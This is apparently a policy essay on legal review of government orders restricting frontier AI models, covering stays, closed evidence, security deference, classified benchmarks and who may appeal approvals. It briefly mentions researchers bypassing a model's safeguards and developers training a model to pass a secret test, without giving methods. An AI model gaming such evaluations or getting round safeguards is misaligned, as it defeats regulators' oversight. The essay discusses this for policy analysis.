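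The FRONTIER Act appears to be stricter. Under paragraph (k)(4), the court may stay a final order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, the developer must prove the order unlawful before it can get a stay, which would defeat much of the purpose of a stay. A judge might accept a provisional view of the merits, since paragraph (k)(3) implies that the court can suspend an order once the developer has sued. Congress should clarify whether a provisional view is enough.

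A judge may be right to refuse a stay of a safety order even when the developer has a good case. Suppose that keeping a safe model offline for another month costs its developer and customers $200 million, while returning a dangerous one to service would cause $20 billion of harm on average. If there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, a stay has an expected cost of $400 million, about twice that of refusing it. On these invented figures, a judge should grant a stay only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. A developer might fail that test and still be right about the law, because an order can be unlawful for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing technical assessment.

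The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), where it lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the need for realistic exercises outweighed the possible harm to whales. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law.

But under this argument, an official can defeat any application by predicting a large enough catastrophe. A judge should therefore ask for evidence of both the probability and the size of the harm, and should count only the harm that a stay would add. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, returning Fable 5 to customers might have added little danger. Security teams that use a model to find and repair faults are also worse off while it is offline.

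A partial stay would often be better than granting or refusing a full one. The reviewer could let vetted customers use the model under monitoring, much as Commerce did with Mythos 5. It should almost never stay an order against publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall published copies. A stay does not give a first-time applicant a licence, so the statute would have to let the reviewer grant a temporary one.

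### Expedited panels, deadlines and orders that lapse

A legislature could keep a small panel of lawyers and technical members on call. American pilots can already appeal to a similar body, which must decide emergency appeals within 60 days. Courts can move faster when the record is ready. On 18 December 2024, the Supreme Court agreed to hear TikTok's challenge to the law that could ban it in the United States. It heard argument on 10 January and ruled a week later, two days before the ban was due to begin. But the lower court had spent about seven months on the case before that.

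An AI regulator has time to prepare a full file before it refuses a licence, and the law should require it to do so. An emergency order leaves no time for this, so the panel could first rule, within about ten days, on whether the restriction should continue for now, and leave the detailed dispute about the tests until later.

Deciding cases without hearings would also save time. Robbie (2026), in *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings*, reports that Australia passed legislation in February that lets its Administrative Review Tribunal decide some matters on written submissions. This would suit a dispute about whether two scores came from the same test harness, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to believe a tester who says the safeguards were on.

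A fixed deadline needs a rule for what happens if officials miss it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model. To restrict the release for longer, the government would have to identify a legal power and explain its reasons. She points out that during the staged release of GPT-5.6 nobody had defined when the review period began or what would justify extending it.

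Release by default would make the government bear the consequences of its own delay, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the regulator was short of staff. A developer might also cause the delay by handing over its data slowly. American merger law deals with this kind of delay fairly well. Companies must normally wait 30 days before completing a large merger, and if officials ask for more information, the rest of the waiting period does not start until the companies have substantially complied.

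Orders that lapse put the burden of acting on the government, which has to justify each renewal. But a restriction may end before anyone has ruled on it, and the court may then dismiss the case because there is no longer a live dispute. Legion LegalTech's challenge to the Fable 5 letter ended without a ruling after the government withdrew the letter. American courts may still hear a dispute of this kind if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur between the same parties. An AI statute could go further and let the reviewer finish any case a developer brought before the order lapsed.

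### Evidence that the developer cannot see

Closed material is evidence that a decision-maker relies on but withholds from the person affected, usually for national security. Australia allows merits review even when a case involves closed material. The intelligence and security members of its review tribunal sit in private and can review an assessment by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, that someone is a security risk. If a minister certifies that disclosure would harm security, the tribunal can read the evidence without the applicant or their lawyer present. Other agencies must follow the tribunal's findings where they differ from ASIO's assessment.

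There are too few of these cases to show how well the system works. The Administrative Review Tribunal finalised four in its first months, taking a median of 34 weeks, and changed none of the decisions. In July 2026 it had 13 on hand and finalised none.

In Britain, a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate represents the interests of a person excluded from a closed hearing. The advocate can read the secret evidence, argue that the government should disclose more of it, and question witnesses. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the excluded person without permission. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights held in *Chahal* (1996) that existing review was inadequate for a man facing deportation on security grounds. The Justice and Security Act 2013 made closed hearings possible in most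 civil cases, including judicial review.

How much the government must tell the excluded person depends on what is at stake. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which severely restricted their movements, must know enough about the allegations to answer them. In *Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance had no such automatic right. A developer's licence seems closer to the immigration officer's job than to personal liberty.

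A special advocate would probably spot a contradiction between two witnesses but might miss a fault in a cyber benchmark. The developer's engineers could find the fault, but they would be excluded from the closed hearing, so the advocate would need a security-cleared technical expert. The developer should be able to give the advocate and the expert a list of questions before either of them reads the secret evidence.

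American companies have a more limited right, which comes from *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them in September 2012, on the advice of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the government had denied Ralls due process because officials had not shown it the unclassified evidence they relied on or given it a chance to reply.

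The *Ralls* court did not order disclosure of classified evidence or consider whether the wind farms were a danger. Its ruling came 22 months after the president's order, and the parties settled in 2015. But the case might have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the exclusion in export law does not bar constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had to show it any unclassified record of how Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards. The argument would be weaker for a developer applying for its first licence, since Ralls already owned the property that the president ordered it to sell.

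The FRONTIER Act seems to offer more than *Ralls*, because a developer at a hearing is entitled to "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill expressly allows redactions in published orders and allows classified annexes in reports to Congress, but it mentions neither in the clause about hearings. A developer would argue that Congress left them out on purpose. The government would probably reply that Congress must say so more clearly if it wants officials to show secrets to people without clearance.

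Sometimes the government can win without secret evidence. In the TikTok case, it filed classified material that the company could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not relied on the classified material.

### How far courts defer on security

The leading recent British case shows how little a court may examine even after a full hearing. LetterOne, an investment group whose ultimate owners were Russian, bought the British broadband company later known as Upp in 2021. It had consulted the government's investment screening unit beforehand, and the unit raised no concerns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government reviewed the purchase under the National Security and Investment Act and, in December, ordered LetterOne to sell.

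The High Court upheld the order in November 2024, almost two years later, by which time LetterOne had already sold Upp. Covington, a law firm, reports that the court treated assessing security risk as a matter for ministers, who have access to expertise that judges lack and answer to voters. The court also considered judicial restraint appropriate because the assessment involved predicting future danger. The government did not have to show that the owners had done anything wrong, because hostile actors might deceive or pressure them.

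The same reasoning would make an order about an AI model hard to challenge. A developer with a clean record could lose its permission because officials feared that a foreign government would steal the model or trick its staff, and a court would probably accept their prediction.

LetterOne also lost its fairness challenge. The government had to give the company the gist of the case against it, and had done so three times. It did not have to negotiate indefinitely about remedies, so after the company rejected a proposal to give up its veto over high-value contracts at Upp, ministers did not have to offer it again. A court could likewise have little sympathy for a developer that refuses a safeguard during informal talks if the government later chooses a stricter one.

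In *Al-Haq* (2025), the High Court refused to let a human rights group challenge Britain's continued supply of F-35 aircraft parts that might reach Israel. Ministers had suspended other export licences but exempted these parts, saying that stopping them would disrupt the whole F-35 programme. According to HSF Kramer, the judges distinguished questions a court has no power to decide from those it can decide but should approach cautiously. Where a decision depended on international law in such a sensitive area, a court should ask only whether the government's view was "tenable".

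That test concerns treaties and should not apply to a dispute about a model's score. But *Al-Haq* and *LetterOne* together suggest that a British judge would be willing to check whether a developer had a fair chance to answer and would be very reluctant to question the security forecast. *LetterOne* also makes Britain's closed hearings less useful than they look, because a special advocate who finds a weakness in the forecast still has to persuade the judge to act on it.

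### The case for little or no review of security decisions

Supporters of minimal review have a stronger argument than trust in ministers, which is that disclosing secret evidence can do harm. Officials may know from an intercepted message that a hostile group is waiting for a model with a particular ability, and even the gist of that message could reveal how officials obtained it. A secret test can also lose its value once outsiders know what is in it, because a developer could train its model to pass. An attacker could also learn from the test which weaknesses worry the government.

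Opponents of review also argue that a reviewer sees only one case, while intelligence officials can compare it with many other warnings. They consider a reviewer's mistake more serious because people may die, whereas a mistake by officials loses a company money. Congress accepted much of this reasoning when it barred courts from reviewing the president's decisions on foreign purchases of U.S. businesses and excluded export controls from the ordinary rules of administrative procedure.

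Critics reply that outside scrutiny matters most when the evidence is secret, because journalists and independent researchers cannot then catch mistakes. In 2005 police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. She sued, and the government resisted for years, partly by arguing that the relevant information was secret. The trial in December 2013 revealed that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form.

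Ms Ibrahim's case is a good reason to let someone with security clearance check the simple facts. A tester could just as easily record the wrong version of a model, and a reviewer could correct that without questioning any intelligence source. The argument for reviewers to show restraint is much stronger when officials are forecasting what an enemy might do. If classifying evidence prevented all review, officials would also have a reason to classify ordinary test results that might embarrass them.

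Some security disputes need hardly any secret evidence. In June, for example, a tester with a security clearance could have compared the bypassed Fable 5 with other public models in a few days and given the result to a judge in private.

### Appealing against a classified threshold

A developer whose model fails a classified benchmark may not know how far the model fell short, which safeguard to improve, or whether officials tested the version it planned to release. Under the June order, officials use classified benchmarks only to decide which models the voluntary scheme covers. If a licensing law let them refuse permission based on those benchmarks, a right of appeal would be of little use without further rules.

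De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret. But she notes that officials applying export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, give written reasons with narrow redactions, explain how a developer can get a restriction lifted, and allow an appeal to another authority.

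Her comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone measures the length of an encryption key in the same way, but whether a model can "automate a cyberattack" depends on the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule, so a published description could still leave most of the standard hidden. De Mooy mentions training compute as a threshold that is easier to measure, but recommends it only as a first screen, because developers can make a model more capable after training without exceeding it.

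An appeal body could still check a good deal in secret. The regulator could deposit its threshold and scoring rule with the body before testing begins, so a panel could later confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the result. A cleared expert could rerun the test on the model and on rivals already on sale. If an approved rival had scored the same, the panel could demand an explanation without revealing the score. The developer could receive practice tasks of the same type.

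The FRONTIER Act would also make a completely secret threshold difficult to use. An emergency order must describe with "reasonable particularity" the practices that create the risk and state the criteria for lifting the order. The Secretary may redact the published copy, but the bill does not mention redacting the developer's copy.

A developer would still find it almost impossible to argue that a secret threshold was too strict without knowing the number. A special advocate could make that argument in a closed hearing. But the number is largely a choice about acceptable risk, so members of Congress may be better placed to question it. Under the bill, the relevant committees would receive each emergency order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary.

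## Who may appeal, and which mistakes review corrects

A secret threshold can also be too lax. A developer whose model passes it has no reason to appeal, and the people the model might harm usually have no right to do so. If only developers can appeal, review can correct the refusal of a safe model but not the approval of a dangerous one. Australia's Gene Technology Act has the same limit, since only applicants and licence holders can appeal.

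### How one-sided appeals affect a regulator

Masur argues in *Patent Inflation* (2011) that one-sided appeals led the US Patent Office to grant many invalid patents. An inventor could appeal to the Federal Circuit, a specialist court, if the office refused a patent, but nobody could appeal if the office granted one. Appeals cost the office money, and defeats hurt its reputation. The office could avoid both by granting any patent that the court might plausibly allow.

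The law also drifted toward allowing more patents. Most of the refusals that reached the court concerned inventions at or beyond the limits of what the law allowed. The court reversed only about 12% of refusals between 1997 and 2010, but each reversal could set a precedent for a wider range of patents, and the office then relaxed its own standards to match. A tribunal that heard appeals only from refused AI developers could loosen licensing law in the same way.

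Masur lists other one-sided systems, including disability benefits and immigration. In most of them, a successful applicant gains rights only against the government, but a patent holder can sue people who took no part in the application. Like a patent, an AI approval affects people outside the application, who bear much of the risk.

Ouellette (2011) replied that Masur's model is too simple to explain the growth of patents and underestimates the Supreme Court's role. The Patent Office also argued repeatedly for stricter rules than the Federal Circuit wanted, which is hard to explain if the Office mainly wanted to avoid defeat.

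Drug regulators face the opposite pressure. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting consumers. The FDA gained public support, and wider powers in 1962, partly because it had not approved thalidomide. Approving a dangerous product would damage the regulator's reputation, and an approval is hard to withdraw, so the regulator has a reason to wait and learn more.

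In Carpenter's model, the harm observed after a review of length t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the product's true rate of harm, σ is the noise level, and z(t) is a random term with variance t. The error in the estimated rate, X(t)/t, shrinks with the square root of time, so halving it takes a review four times as long. The regulator approves only when the payoff exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more evidence. It may therefore delay approving a product whose benefits already seem to outweigh its dangers.

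The model also predicts quicker approvals for companies that apply often, even those with below-average safety records, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. If that held for AI, a tribunal that heard only appeals against refusals might hear mostly from newer developers and rarely examine the largest companies' models.

Whether developer-only appeals help therefore depends partly on whether the regulator already tends towards caution or leniency. These appeals could offset the caution of a regulator that fears approving a product as harmful as thalidomide, but they would make a regulator too lenient if it is more afraid of a rich developer's lawyers.

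### An example with 100 applications

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, and 10 of the models are dangerous. It refuses 9 of those 10 and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 safe ones. A tribunal then rehears all 27 refusals and decides each case correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the regulator was right. On average, it releases 14.4 of the 18 safe models and 1.8 of the 9 dangerous ones. Because that is 8 safe models for every dangerous one, the rehearings do more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model does less than 8 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

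If the tribunal instead reheard all 73 approvals, it would have an 80% chance of stopping the one dangerous model, but it would also stop an average of 14.4 of the 72 safe ones. This would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than 18 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If it does between 8 and 18 times as much harm, it would be better to leave all the regulator's decisions in place.

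If a review body can rehear refusals, a model gets a second chance to pass, but if it rehears approvals, the model has to pass twice. By deciding who may appeal, a legislature therefore also decides how cautious the whole system will be, even if it never discusses acceptable risk.

The example assumes that every model is either safe or dangerous, that all mistakes of the same kind are equally harmful, and that hearings cost nothing. It also assumes that every refused developer appeals and that the regulator does not change its behaviour in anticipation of appeals. Masur's argument gives reason to doubt this last assumption. The result depends heavily on the share of dangerous models. If only one application in 100 were dangerous and everyone remained as accurate, rehearing refusals would be worthwhile until licensing a dangerous model was 88 times as harmful as refusing a safe one, instead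 of 8 times.

The table shows how deference and shared mistakes change the result.

| What the tribunal does | Safe models | Dangerous models | Pays if a dangerous release costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehears refusals independently | 14.4 released | 1.8 released | Less than 8 wrongful refusals |
| Rehears refusals with deference | 9 released | 0.45 released | Less than 20 |
| Rehears refusals but repeats half the regulator's mistakes | 9 released | 1.5 released | Less than 6 |
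| Rehears approvals independently | 14.4 stopped | 0.8 stopped | More than 18 |

The deferential tribunal overturns a refusal only on strong evidence, and in this version it releases half of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones. It does better than the independent tribunal whenever a dangerous release does more harm than 4 wrongful refusals. But deference helps only if it makes the tribunal more selective. If the tribunal upheld every second refusal without reading the file, both figures would halve and the limit would stay at 8.

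In the third row, the tribunal is still right 80% of the time, but the same faulty tests often mislead both it and the regulator, so it misses more wrongful refusals. If it repeated all the regulator's mistakes, it would release no safe models and one dangerous one. A tribunal that can order a fresh test is less likely to share the regulator's mistakes.

### Who can challenge an approval in the United States

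A federal court will consider whether an approval was wrong only if the challenger has standing. According to Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the challenger must show an injury that the defendant's conduct likely caused and that the court could likely remedy. In that case, doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued the FDA for relaxing its rules on mifepristone, an abortion pill. They neither prescribed nor used it, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing.

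The doctors said they might have to treat women with complications, which would violate their consciences and take time and money. The Court replied that federal law protects doctors who refuse on grounds of conscience, and that the predicted losses of time and money were too speculative. The associations pointed to what they had spent studying the drug and campaigning against it, but the Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The plaintiffs would not have standing even if nobody else could sue, because some disputes are left to the political process.

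An AI safety group would probably get the same result if it tested an approved model at its own expense and found it dangerous. A hospital that feared more cyberattacks would be in the same position as the doctors. A company with evidence that criminals had used the model against it would have a better case, but only after the harm had happened.

Unions and health groups that challenged a federal asbestos rule as too weak recently lost for a similar reason. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held in November that general claims about a higher risk of exposure did not establish standing. Industry groups that thought the rule too strict also lost, because they had not filed evidence that it injured a particular member. A business under a costly rule can usually supply that evidence in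 a later challenge, but people exposed to a small, widespread risk may never be able to.

State governments may have more success. Louisiana, which bans most abortions, challenged the FDA's decision to let doctors prescribe mifepristone online and send it by post. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the state had standing in an order of 1 May, reproduced in Danco Laboratories' *Appendix to Application to Stay the Judgment* (2026). The court found that the policy interfered with Louisiana's law and that the state had paid $92,000 for emergency care for two women. By the same reasoning, a state might challenge a federal AI approval if it had paid to repair public computers after an attack that used the model.

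That route is still uncertain. The Supreme Court paused the order on 14 May, and in September a Fifth Circuit panel asked Louisiana's lawyer tough questions about standing, as Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports.

Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, only a developer could request a hearing, apply for rescission or sue over an unauthorised restriction. Nobody would have an express right to challenge the Commerce Secretary's decision not to restrict a model. General law would not help outsiders much either, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not decisions not to act, so the public might never know that officials had considered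 acting.

### Systems that let outsiders object

Congress has more freedom over who may appear before an agency than over who may sue in court. By statute, anyone except a patent's owner can ask the Patent Office to reconsider the patent on certain grounds. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used an earlier version of this procedure against a patent on human embryonic stem cells. It lost and appealed, but the Federal Circuit dismissed the appeal in 2014 because the patent had not injured the group. An AI tribunal inside the executive branch could likewise hear from researchers, but researchers who lost there might be unable to go to court, while a developer who lost could.

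Broadcasting offers an example of users getting an approval overturned. In the 1960s, civil rights campaigners opposed the licence renewal of WLBT, a television station in Mississippi, saying its programmes discriminated against Black viewers. The communications regulator would not let them take part because they had suffered no economic injury. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit held that representatives of the audience had a right to be heard, and in 1969 it set aside the renewal. The judges doubted that objectors would swamp the regulator, which could limit how many took part.

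In New South Wales, an Australian state, some objectors can obtain full merits review of an approval. After the state approved the expansion of a coal mine near the village of Bulga in 2012, a residents' association appealed. The Land and Environment Court reconsidered the project's noise, effects on wildlife and economic benefits, and refused permission in 2013. Two years later, the state approved a similar expansion after holding public hearings, which removed the residents' right to a merits appeal.

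### The value of objectors and the risk of obstruction

Outsiders could make the review of approvals much more useful if they chose the right cases. Suppose they challenge only 10 of the regulator's 73 approvals in the example, with an even chance that the dangerous model is among them. The tribunal would stop 0.4 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones on average. Those hearings would do more good than harm if a dangerous release were more than about 5 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The threshold is 18 times when the tribunal rehears every approval, and it would also be 18 times if the outsiders chose at random.

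Researchers who have tested a model are the most likely to choose the right decisions to appeal, provided they can see the regulator's evidence. Users can report failures that a laboratory trial missed, but many would notice them only after release. Competitors have the money and technical knowledge to appeal, and American courts have long allowed some of them to sue. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station challenge a rival's licence because a business facing financial loss might be the only one with enough interest to point out the regulator's legal errors. But an AI company would also benefit from delaying a rival's safe model, so its appeal would be weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

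The mifepristone litigation shows how disruptive a challenge can be. CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds mail access to abortion pill mifepristone for now* reports that the manufacturers complained of chaos for patients, providers and pharmacies after the May order, which applied even in states where abortion is legal. Former FDA leaders told the Supreme Court that the order would "upend" the drug approval system, according to NHPR's *The Supreme Court keeps abortion pill mifepristone available by telehealth* (2026). Yet the FDA had admitted a "lack of adequate consideration" behind its earlier approvals of the rules. Louisiana wanted to enforce its abortion ban, but its criticism of the evidence could still be correct.

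The FDA filed no brief at the Supreme Court, so the manufacturers had to defend the policy. An AI law should make the developer a party whenever someone challenges its approval, because the government may have changed its mind or not want to defend the decision.

A public advocate could reduce the risk of obstruction. Many American states fund an official to represent customers when a utility wants to raise prices. An AI advocate could see confidential test results, receive complaints from researchers and users, and bring a limited number of appeals each year. A government that wanted lenient approvals could appoint a timid advocate, so researchers should also be able to ask the tribunal for permission to appeal. They could be required to identify a specific error within a short period, much as objectors to a nuclear licence must. Competitors could submit evidence without a right to appeal.

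### Approvals that nobody can reverse

A regulator that wrongly refuses a model delays its release but can approve it later, whereas it cannot recall weights that it wrongly let a developer publish. Under the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a later order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was running them independently.

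An approval is easier to reverse if the developer keeps the weights and sells access, because the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Suppose a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal if its weights were public, but only 5 times as much if the developer hosted it and shut it down early. On the example's figures, rehearing refusals would be worthwhile for hosted models, and rehearing approvals would be worthwhile for published weights. The lower figure for hosted models assumes that someone notices the danger quickly. Switching off a hosted model cannot undo a weapon already built with its help, and thieves could copy the weights before the shutdown.

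The timing of an appeal should depend on whether the developer plans to publish the model's weights or host the model. A challenge to the release of weights is useful only before they are published, so the law could delay an approval's effect for perhaps 30 days while objectors examine the evidence. A hosted model could normally go on sale during the challenge, though the tribunal could suspend it.

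Carpenter's regulator waits because it expects to learn something. An AI regulator could learn from real use by approving hosted access first and deciding several months later whether the weights may be published. But records of hosted use would be incomplete evidence for that decision, because people who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove safeguards that hosted users cannot alter.
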